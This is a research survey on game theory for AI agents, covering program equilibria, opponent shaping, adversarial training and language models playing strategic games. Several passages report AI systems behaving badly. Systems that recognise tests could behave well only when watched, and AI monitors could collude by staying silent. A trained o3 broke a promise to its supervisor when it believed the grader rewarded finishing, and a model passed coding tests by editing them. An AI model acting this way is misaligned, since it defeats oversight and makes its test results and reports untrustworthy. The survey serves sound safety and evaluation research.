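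Tennenholtz's equilibrium is fragile, because a program with one extra space in its code no longer counts as identical. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) instead uses programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about what the other will prove. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it is provable, both programs find the proof and cooperate, which makes it true. The system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove that both cooperate, and they do. Such a program never cooperates with a defector, provided that the system proves only true statements.

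The outcomes of these games are often hard to foresee, as *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) emphasises. One open problem was what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove its opponent cooperates meets one that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved it for a particular proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit the program that defects by default, so it must defect while the other cooperates.

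Proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler program, which cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When it meets a copy of itself, the two run each other about a hundred times on average before one cooperates without running the other. Each caller then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. Against this program, one that always defects gets 1.03 on average, while one that always cooperates gets 3.

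With three players the simple method fails, because each program has to run two others, each of which runs two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs of this type cannot reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) explains that Tennenholtz had avoided endless computation by allowing only programs without loops.

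These results depend on how much information each program has about the other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other program, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. Knowing that the other agent comes from the same company, or having a sample of its past answers, therefore helps only to the extent that it reveals what the agent will do this time.

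Agents would also have to find these equilibria by learning. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study agents that each adjust a single number, $\theta_i$, to raise their own payoff. Agent $i$ cooperates with a probability that increases with $\theta_i + \gamma\theta_j$, so $\gamma$ measures how strongly it responds to the other agent's number. Starting from equal chances of cooperating and defecting, the agents move towards cooperation if

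$$\gamma > \frac{T + P - R - S}{R + T - P - S},$$

where $R$ is the payoff from mutual cooperation, $P$ from mutual defection, $T$ from defecting alone and $S$ from cooperating alone. With the payoffs above, the threshold is 1/3. Each agent loses 1 by cooperating but gains 3 if the other does, so raising its own number pays if the other responds at least a third as strongly. When the agents had to learn how strongly to respond as well, starting from no response at all, they did not reliably reach cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld likewise note that program equilibrium explains what rational designers could submit, but not how an agent could work it out for itself.

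### Similar agents and the risk of exploitation

Two copies of the same agent may not need any of these arrangements. An agent that follows evidential decision theory would choose 7 against an exact copy in the quality game, much as Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperate with their copies. It would also choose 7 if it thought a match only 25% likely and expected the other to choose 0 otherwise, since 7 would then yield 2.25 on average and 0 would yield 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work showing that one standard learning method leads to behaviour closer to causal decision theory, which ignores the evidence an agent's own choice gives about the other's, while other methods lead to evidential behaviour. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) offers a way to avoid the dispute between the two theories. Its agents observe how similar they are and can make cooperation depend on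 that, so a player who switches to a less similar agent may lose the other's cooperation.

The main argument for keeping individual rationality is that others can exploit an agent that lacks it. An agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gets 0 against a defector, when it could have got 1 by defecting. Duclaux and colleagues point out that in a population of such agents, defectors would earn more and spread, whereas no program in their collection earns more against the proof-seeking program than that program earns against itself. An evidential agent is safe from exploitation only if it correctly judges how similar its opponent is to itself, and an opponent that can fake similarity would gain by doing so.

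How much an agent loses by being exploited depends on the game. In the quality game, an agent that always chooses 7 still gets 6 against an opponent that fully exploits it, three times what two rational agents get. The objection is therefore strong against unconditional cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but weak against commitments that leave an agent better off even when the other side responds selfishly.

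### Misreporting goals to one's own agent

The same advantage gives people a reason to mislead the agents that act for them. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users who each report their goals to a no-regret learning agent that plays a repeated game for them. A user may do better by reporting false goals, even though the agent will pursue whatever goals it is given, because the other agents learn from its behaviour and a false report can change how they play.

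Their example is a market with two firms, with the numbers scaled up here for convenience. The price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units produced, and each unit costs a firm 60 dollars to make. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs, and the agents learn how much to produce.

| Reported costs | Units produced | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 60 | 20 and 20 | 80 | 400 and 400 |
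| One reports 45, the other 60 | 30 and 15 | 75 | 450 and 225 |
| Both report 48 | 24 and 24 | 72 | 288 and 288 |

The firm that reports a cost of 45 dollars makes its own agent produce too much, but the other agent learns to produce less, and the firm gains more from this than it loses by overproducing. Both firms have this incentive, and when each firm's report is the best reply to the other's, both earn less than if they had reported truthfully. Customers gain from the lower price, whereas other algorithms have learned to charge high prices.

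Kolumbus and Nisan prove a more general result for games in which iterated elimination leaves one outcome. If a player would get more by committing first and letting the other respond, that player gains by misreporting its payoffs, as long as it can report a wide enough range of them. In the quality game, a user could tell its agent that high quality is valuable for its own sake, so that the agent settles on 7 and the user gets 6. The proof assumes that truthful agents would end up at the one outcome that survives elimination, so the result needs learners that eliminate dominated actions. Kolumbus and Nisan justify the assumption by saying that such games have only one coarse correlated equilibrium, but the agents that always match each other's quality are a counterexample.

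In games like matching pennies, one user can gain by misreporting, but when both users choose their best reports, they get the same payoffs as if they had told the truth. An incentive-aware agent that observes another agent's behaviour may learn only the goals that the other agent's user reported. For example, someone who inferred the first firm's costs from its output would conclude that each unit costs it 45 dollars to make.

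### Tests of systems that reason about the tester

Testing an AI system is also a game if the system acts on what it believes about the test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that tests of advanced systems will remain informative only if they account for this. The system only needs to behave as if it reasoned strategically, even if it has no desires or consciousness. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved this way when they detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

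In the main example, a company tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and releases it if it never writes insecure code. There is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned, which here means it prefers to write insecure code once released. An aligned assistant always passes the test.

| Misaligned system | Chance that it passes | Chance that a system that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code in 1% of tasks, whatever happens | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
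| Acts strategically but cannot tell tests from real use | 37% | 27% |
| Acts strategically and can tell them apart | 100% | 50% |

In the second case, the system weighs the benefit of writing insecure code against the risk that the company will catch it and not release it. Its best choice is to write insecure code in about one task in a thousand. The test then catches most misaligned systems and restrains the rest, which write insecure code about ten times in 10,000 uses. In the third case, passing the test provides no evidence that the system is aligned. More tests would help in the second case but not in the third. This restates, in another setting, the theorem about hidden differences between programs. If the tester sees only behaviour under test, a system that recognises tests can behave differently elsewhere without the tester noticing.

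Kovařík and colleagues consider several objections. Some people would wait for more evidence of such behaviour, but strategic systems might not provide it, and solutions may take time to develop. Others expect developers will always be able to make tests realistic, or to detect deception by examining a system's internals. Kovařík and colleagues reply that both are guesses about future methods, and that a system might also learn to mislead such an examination. A further objection is that work on better tests creates false confidence, because sufficiently advanced systems will recognise any test as a test.

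The numbers in the table come from a deliberately simple model, which assumes that the system has a consistent goal and a well-calculated strategy, though real systems may have neither. A system can also misjudge what the tester wants, as in Foxabbott and colleagues' example, where it hid its capabilities when the test was about honesty. But the comparison shows how much a conclusion about safety can depend on an unstated assumption that the system does not adjust its behaviour to the test.

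### Why the UK AI Security Institute wants several solution concepts

A solution concept is a rule for predicting how agents will play, such as rationalisability or Nash equilibrium. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) research agenda, includes the question of how well alignment methods hold up under different solution concepts and modelling assumptions. One reason to study this is that AI agents may be better than people at making credible commitments, for instance by sharing some of their code.

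AISI suggests that subgame perfect equilibrium may be too narrow for such agents. This refinement of Nash equilibrium allows only threats and promises that an agent would want to carry out when the time came. Suppose one agent can give another $10, which triples to $30, and the recipient can then return any amount. A selfish recipient would keep all $30, so in the subgame perfect equilibrium the first agent gives nothing. But if the recipient's code visibly commits it to returning $15, both agents gain. An analysis that considered only subgame perfect equilibria would miss this outcome.

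Missing an outcome can be dangerous because some alignment proposals rely on AI systems to monitor one another. Duclaux and colleagues model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which staying silent is cooperating and reporting the other system is defecting. The human overseers want both systems to defect. With the payoffs above, the prediction of whether they will defect depends on the analyst's assumptions.

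| Assumption about the two systems | When both may stay silent |
|---|---|
| They meet once and choose independently | Never, because reporting dominates silence |
| They meet repeatedly | If each values the next meeting at least a third as much as this one |
| They can read each other's code | If each runs a program that stays silent only with an identical one |
| They treat their own choice as evidence about the other | If each thinks a matching choice more than two thirds likely |
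| They can make binding payments | If each promises the other more than 1 for staying silent |

So a proof that monitoring works under the first assumption would provide little assurance about two copies of the same model. AISI asks what "independent" must mean for proposals that rely on independent systems. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, giving programs more information about each other generally increased cooperation. This suggests that developers could discourage collusion by limiting what systems can learn about one another, but the same limits would make cooperation harder in the quality game, where people want it.

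AISI also wants better models of agents with limited abilities. Researchers can model agents by extrapolating from current systems, calculating what perfectly rational agents would do, or limiting the agents' computation. AISI asks whether behavioural economics or other approaches would give meaningfully different predictions. Debate is a proposed method in which AI systems argue before a judge, and AISI also asks whether its equilibria would change under other models of bounded rationality.

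## Experiments that train agents in simulated games

Most programs that learn to play games use reinforcement learning. The program follows a policy, a rule that assigns each action a probability based on what the program observes. In modern systems the policy is a neural network. After each batch of games, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that earned higher rewards than average more likely. This works well when the environment stays the same. But when several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, so an agent may be improving its response to behaviour that its opponent has already abandoned.

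Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that independent learners can do badly in two repeated games. In matching pennies, two independent learners ended up with nearly deterministic strategies, which a learning opponent can easily exploit, so play never settled at the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent got −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected, while a lone defector got 0 and the other agent −3. Independent learners settled on mutual defection, the outcome with the lowest total payoff, and averaged −1.98.

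### Opponent shaping

Foerster and colleagues' remedy, known as LOLA, was the first method of opponent shaping for reinforcement learning. A LOLA agent does not maximise its payoff against the opponent as it is now. It maximises the payoff it will get after the opponent's next learning step, which it can influence. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the two agents' parameters and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected total payoffs. Agent 1 changes its parameters by

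$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2,$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the sizes of the two agents' learning steps. An independent learner uses only the first term. In the second term, the last factor measures how a change in agent 1's behaviour alters what agent 2 will learn, and the factor in brackets measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 changes.

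A single round of matching pennies, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, shows the effect. If the matcher shows heads with probability $x$ and the opponent with probability $y$, the matcher's update is

$$4\delta\,(y - \tfrac12) - 16\,\delta\eta\,(x - \tfrac12).$$

The second term pulls the matcher's own strategy back towards 1/2. The equations that illustrated Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem lack this term. The theorem covers agents that don't know each other's payoffs, so it doesn't apply to LOLA, which uses the other agent's payoff, $V^2$. In the repeated game, LOLA agents reached the equilibrium in almost every run.

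In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Answering defection with defection makes cooperation more rewarding for a learning opponent, so the second term in LOLA's update favours this response.

| First agent | Second agent | Payoffs per round |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | Independent learner | −1.99 and −1.99 |
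| LOLA | Independent learner | −1.28 and −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 and −1.04 |
| LOLA | LOLA that expects a LOLA opponent | −1.14 and −1.17 |

An agent therefore gains by switching to LOLA, whether the other agent uses the first or the second method. It gains nothing further by switching to the more elaborate version in the last row.

These agents had access to each other's exact parameters, which competitors would be unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that estimated the parameters from behaviour, in a game where two agents collect coins and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents picked their own colour about 80% of the time when they had the exact parameters and about 60% when they used estimates. LOLA also assumes that the opponent is an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA.

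Later methods removed some of these requirements. Model-free opponent shaping (2022) treats the opponent's whole learning process as one long game and learns by trial and error how to steer it. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) derives an update that takes the other agents' learning into account without LOLA's second derivatives. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets the opponent's beliefs instead of its parameters, which is closer to how a person would try to influence a rival.

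Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the trial-and-error approach to two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The opponent updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaping agent updated its parameters only after every five episodes, and its prompt contained a running count of past outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection gives each agent a payoff of 1, the shaper averaged 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, which kept the opponent cooperating, and then gradually stopped. In a stag hunt, where both agents do best if they coordinate on the riskier action, shaping raised both agents' payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96.

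The opponent in the prisoner's dilemma could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, so its final policy was far from a best response to the shaper. The result is as much evidence of how badly a simple learner can go wrong as of the shaper's skill.

### Training for reciprocity

Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues published in 2025, needs no second derivatives and is cheap enough for larger models. An action's advantage, $A$, is how much better it does than the policy's average in the same situation. An ordinary algorithm makes agent 1's action in round $t$ more likely in proportion to $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

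$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts rounds further away. The derivation assumes that the opponent is a quantal responder with precision $\beta$. Suppose $\beta\gamma$ is 1 and an action costs agent 1 an advantage of 1 but gives agent 2 an advantage of 3. If agent 1's recent advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and training makes the action more likely. If they add up to −2, the total is −7, and training makes it less likely. The agent thus learns to help the other after good treatment and to hurt it after bad treatment. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two agents, with one extra term for each.

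Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models need Advantage Alignment, since they start out with cooperative habits learned from people. After ordinary reinforcement learning, models from several families all lost those habits and played greedily in three games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its name and action labels disguised. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 2.96 per round in the prisoner's dilemma when trained with Advantage Alignment, compared with 1.0 for the same training without the term that Advantage Alignment adds.

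Their hardest game, Trust-and-Split, comes closer to testing incentive awareness. In each round, two agents divide some coins. Each agent privately sees a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The agents exchange one message each and then propose a split. Since the roles change between rounds, an agent has to find out each time what the other wants.

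| Pairing | Average payoffs |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 27.5 each |
| Two agents trained on the sum of both payoffs | 49.9 each |
| One of these cooperators and one ordinary learner | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and ordinary learner | 26.2 and 30.0 |

Ordinary learners told the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins. Advantage Alignment agents mostly left the coins to whichever agent valued them more, but stopped doing so when the other agent was greedy. Piche and colleagues also trained a new agent to exploit a fixed opponent. It succeeded against gpt-oss-120b with low reasoning effort, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. When the opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, cooperating was the most profitable behaviour it found.

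The training is still unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to the model Olmo 3, its outputs became malformed. The algorithm also needs the other agent's advantages during training, though the finished agent does not. A developer has these in a simulator but not in a market with competitors.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cooperate without any shaping term. The agents were small sequence models that played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, and had to work out from the moves whom it was facing. Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps, and they tested each step separately.

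1. Varied opponents teach an agent to identify its opponent's strategy and adapt to it within a single game.
2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion: another learner can reward its cooperation just enough to keep it going while taking the larger share.
3. When two agents both try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both end up cooperating.

When Weis and colleagues told the agents who they were playing, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up in mutual defection. This suggests that cooperation depended on having to infer the opponent's type. But the agents inferred strategies, not payoffs, so they could not have predicted how a partner would react to a change in its incentives.

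### Self-sabotage

Opponent shaping can also help to find an agent's weaknesses. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a developer can train an adversary to minimise the agent's payoff, then train the agent to cope with it. This goes wrong in cooperative games, as in an example adapted from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025). Two robots carrying a table get 1 each if they head for the same door, left or right, and 0 otherwise. The second robot can also drop the table, in which case both get −1. An adversary in the second robot's place drops the table every time, so the first robot gets −1 whatever it does and learns nothing.

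Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the adversary acts against its own interest in the game. Their solution is to allow the adversary only policies that would make sense with some partner. If $O_i$ is the adversarial objective and $\mathrm{BR}$ the set of best responses, agent $i$ solves

$$\max_{\pi_i}\; O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i}) \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}.$$

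Dropping the table is never a best response, so the adversary has to choose a door. If the first robot always goes left, the adversary goes right, which would be sensible if its partner also went right. The first robot can learn from this, and its safest policy is to choose each door half the time, which scores 0.5 on average with any partner that keeps hold of the table.

### Rational policy gradient

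A learning algorithm cannot easily check whether a policy is a best response to something. Rational policy gradient makes sure of it indirectly by giving each adversarial agent a training partner, called a manipulator. The two have different objectives:

$$\text{agent: } \max_{\pi_i} U_i(\pi_i, \pi^M_{-i}), \qquad \text{manipulator: } \max_{\pi^M_{-i}} O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m).$$

The agent tries only to maximise its own reward when playing with its manipulator, so it has no incentive to sabotage. The manipulator pursues the adversarial objective, but it can affect that objective only by choosing what the agent learns to respond to. Each update has four steps.

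1. Copies of the agents take one or more practice learning steps with their manipulators.
2. The updated copies play one another, which shows how well they meet the adversarial objective.
3. Each manipulator changes its policy in the direction that would have improved that result, taking into account its effect on the practice steps, as in LOLA.
4. The real agents take one ordinary learning step with their manipulators.

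The manipulators are needed only during training. A manipulator could achieve its objective by leaving its agent so unprepared for other partners that the agent fails with them by accident. To prevent this, Lauffer and colleagues also train the agents a little with the partners they will meet in evaluation, giving this practice a weight of 10 to 15% in the larger games.

Lauffer and colleagues rebuilt several adversarial methods in this way and tested them in small matrix games, a coin-collecting game, simplified versions of the card game Hanabi, and Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare soup together. One of these methods, adversarial diversity, trains pairs of agents to do well together but badly with members of other pairs, in order to find different ways of playing. The table gives the results for a small Overcooked kitchen.

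| Method | Score with own partner | Score with another pair's member |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi, an earlier attempt to prevent sabotage | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

The scores in the first two rows are low because the agents stood in front of the plates to block their partners, so they aren't evidence of incompatible strategies. The last row suggests that this kitchen has hardly any incompatible strategies.

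The method also found a real weakness in an agent trained only with copies of itself. The agent relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise. An adversary that moved anticlockwise, which is just as sensible, reduced the score from 240 to 4.6.

Lauffer and colleagues compared two attacks on trained agents in a version of the coin game where the agents can't see each other. The agents earn at most 1 each time they meet holding coins of the same colour. One attack minimises the agent's payoff, and the other maximises its regret, measured here as how much better a partner trained for that adversary would do than the agent.

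| How the agent learned | Payoff in training | Under payoff attack | Under regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With a rational adversary that minimises payoff | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| With a rational adversary that maximises regret | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Agents trained against rational adversaries did much better under the regret attack than the agent trained with copies of itself, and somewhat worse under the payoff attack. The payoff attack revealed almost none of the weakness in the first row, so a good score under one attack is weak evidence that an agent is robust. Without the rationality condition, every agent scored 0 because the adversary refused to collect any coins.

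Adding manipulators made training for diversity about three times slower, and the gradients are so noisy that training needs large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that their agents' final policies are best responses to anything. Practising with other partners loosens this condition a little further.

### Best responses to irrational partners

Lauffer and colleagues call a policy rational if it is a best response to at least one partner policy, even a foolish one. In a finite two-agent game, this requirement removes exactly the dominated actions, which is the first round of iterated elimination. Rationalisability also requires the partner's policy to be a best response to a rationalisable policy. The offer of 900 dollars for a used car is rational in Lauffer and colleagues' sense but not rationalisable, because it is a best response only if some owners act irrationally.

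In principle, one could extend the method by giving each manipulator its own manipulator. Each added layer would enforce roughly one more round of elimination, but would also require differentiating through another layer of learning. This might be practical for two or three rounds, but not for the 99 rounds of a used-car market with 50 sellers. Simpler learners also run into exponential delays when elimination takes that many rounds.

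The weaker condition may be better for testing robustness, because people and programs do sometimes play dominated actions, and a deployed agent could meet a partner that has adapted to such behaviour. The stronger condition matters more for predicting what competent agents will do, since an adversary that satisfies only the weaker one may reveal problems that would never arise among such agents.

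### Poker and Diplomacy

The best-known game-playing systems relied on neither condition. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It approximated a Nash equilibrium by playing against itself with a regret-minimising algorithm, then refined its strategy during play by searching ahead. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average against anyone. The program therefore needed no model of its particular opponents, and their payoffs were the negative of its own.

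In Diplomacy, by contrast, seven players negotiate in private and form alliances. Playing an equilibrium learned among programs that trained together does not protect a program against people who play differently. Meta's Cicero (2022) therefore combined planning with a model of human play learned from records of past games. It chose moves that had a high expected payoff and did not depart too far from what people would do. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than once. Both systems relied on fixed rules that define what winning means for everyone, whereas a negotiating assistant would have to find out what the other side wants.

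### Rewarding language models for predicting opponents

Language models can also train by self-play, with the result of each game as the reward. He, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strat-Reasoner* that this reward is too coarse because it does not show whether the model lost through bad reasoning or bad luck. Their method also rewards the model for understanding its opponent. On every turn, the model writes down what it thinks the opponent intended by its last move, what it thinks the opponent expects it to do now, what it intends to do, and what it expects the opponent to do next.

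The training system compares the first of these with the intention that the opponent wrote down, the second with the opponent's written prediction, and the last with the opponent's actual next move. A copy of the original model rates the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, and the average of the three ratings is the score for that turn. The model produces several alternative answers for each position, so training can favour the answers that score above the average for that position. The algorithm adds this signal to the usual one from the game's result.

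He and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and a miniature Hanabi. They then tested each copy on a larger game of the same kind. The opponents were search programs in the board games and programs playing a Nash equilibrium in poker. The table compares the results with those of MARSHAL, a self-play method from 2025. Where a game distinguishes between moving first and second, the table shows the average of the two scores.

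| Game | Before training | MARSHAL | Strat-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 67.9 | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| Kuhn poker | 70.4 | 74.5 | 92.3 |
| Miniature Hanabi | 58.5 | 77.1 | 80.2 |
| Connect Four (new to Strat-Reasoner) | 60.6 | 68.8 | 72.6 |
| Leduc poker (new to Strat-Reasoner) | 58.8 | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| Larger Hanabi (new to Strat-Reasoner) | 55.5 | 65.7 | 68.6 |

The gains carry over to three new games, where Strat-Reasoner outscores both the untrained model and MARSHAL. In poker, however, its lead over MARSHAL shrinks from 18 points to less than 1, so much of what the model learned from Kuhn poker may be specific to that game. SPIRAL, another self-play method from 2025, scored slightly lower on Leduc poker than the untrained model, so self-play doesn't guarantee progress. Each new game closely resembles one from training, so the results don't show whether the skill would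 help in a negotiation or a market.

The rewards for accurate predictions do seem to matter, since in miniature Hanabi a model that used the same written format without them did no better than the baseline. But two of the three comparisons reward agreement with what the opponent wrote, and a model's account of its reasoning can bear little relation to how it chose. Real opponents don't publish their intentions, so a developer could use this method only with simulated ones.

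### Learning what the grader wants

Training can also make a model attentive to the incentives its developers set. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's answers. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

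Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and company leaders who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate. If each copy writes in the style that the grader rewards in its documents, the copies behave differently, and the size of the difference measures how strongly the model favours the grader's preference over the leaders' preference.

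Giving the model a belief about only the grader did not work. In early experiments, models trained to please one party inferred its wishes from whatever another party was said to want. A model that served its users might therefore adopt the grader's style because it assumed users liked it too. Making the grader's and users' preferences conflict rules out that explanation.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and a fictitious EU law at later stages. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts between two of these other parties. The shift toward the grader was clear in tests with short programming tasks but weak or uncertain in some others.

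The next experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late model recalled that company leaders regard any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the unit tests, and broke its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

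This resembles the incentive-awareness test proposed for the used-car buyer, which changes another party's payoffs to see whether the agent adapts. The late model adapted immediately to a new belief about what the grader wanted, without any new rewards. Unlike the buyer, the model needed to know only what would earn a high score, not how a rival with its own aims would act, because the grader's preferences determine the model's own reward.

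Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests provided an independent check of the method. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed tests by editing them. On short programming tasks, this version followed the grader's preferred style by a margin of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar version of Kimi K2.5, the margin was only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original, which fits Redwood's impression that this version had a weaker tendency to cheat.

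The evidence that the tendency grows with training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The invented documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways, but this cannot easily explain the increase because every stage used the same documents. Højmark and colleagues expect the method to become less reliable if future models can recognise planted beliefs.

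## Experiments that test language models in games

Most people who use a language model to negotiate or bid do not train it for the task, so researchers also test finished models. They usually describe a game in a prompt, ask the model for a move, and repeat this many times. Researchers can often learn little from the move alone. In the 11–20 money request game, published by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein in 2012, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets another 20. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. The best response to 11 is 20, because nobody may ask for 10. All ten requests are therefore rationalisable. Even 11, which looks like a mistake, is the best choice for a player who expects the other to ask for 12. To judge a model's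 choice in this game, a tester needs to know what the model expected its opponent to do.

### Best responses to a given belief

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separate a model's belief about its opponent, its evaluation of the actions given that belief, and its final choice. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in three games: guessing two thirds of the average, the 11–20 game, and a new game defined only by a six-by-six payoff table. This game has no story and uses letters for actions, so the models could not have read about it.

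In the first experiment, the prompt supplied the model's belief about its opponent by stating how many steps ahead the opponent reasons. Most of the models could find the best response even to opponents who reason many steps ahead. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did clearly better than the others. Many of the errors in the guessing game were arithmetic slips. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the right number, and widening this margin to 10% often improved the scores noticeably.

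These models could therefore evaluate actions and choose well once they had a belief. When they had to form the belief themselves, most reasoned three or four steps ahead in the guessing game, although they were capable of more. The number of steps also depended on the opponent named in the prompt. The table gives the most common number of steps for six of the models, where "all" means going straight to the equilibrium guess of 0.

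| Model | Against a human | Against a language model | Against an expert | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | All | All | All |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 2 | 4 | All | All |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 3 | All | All |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 3 | 4 | 4 | All |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | All | All | All |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | All | 5 | All |

A player who reasons two steps ahead guesses about 22, which was close to the winning number in the Danish newspaper competition. Five of the eight models most often made this guess against a human, so they would have done well against real people. They may have learned it from published results instead of working it out, but a belief about how people play can be useful either way.

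In the only Nash equilibrium of the 11–20 game, players ask for 15 and 16 with probability 25% each, 17 with 20%, 18 with 15%, 19 with 10% and 20 with 5%. Several models kept to this range but nearly always asked for the same one or two amounts, and raising the setting for output randomness made little difference. This can be rational in a single game, because any request from 15 to 20 is a best response to the equilibrium mixture and earns 20 on average. When the game repeats, however, an opponent can exploit the pattern. If a model always asks for 19, an opponent who notices can ask for 18 and collect 38 every time.

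### Forming beliefs from an opponent's moves

Sobotka and colleagues, who used classifiers to decode beliefs from the activations of three open models, also tested how well those models identify an opponent from its moves. The prompt described two possible types of opponent in a repeated game with two actions. In the easiest version, the types differed in how often they played each action. In the hardest, they differed only in their payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play and compare that with the opponent's moves. This version is close to a direct test of incentive awareness. With the larger models, both the decoded and the stated beliefs were right more than 75% of the time in the easiest version, but accuracy in the hardest was sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing.

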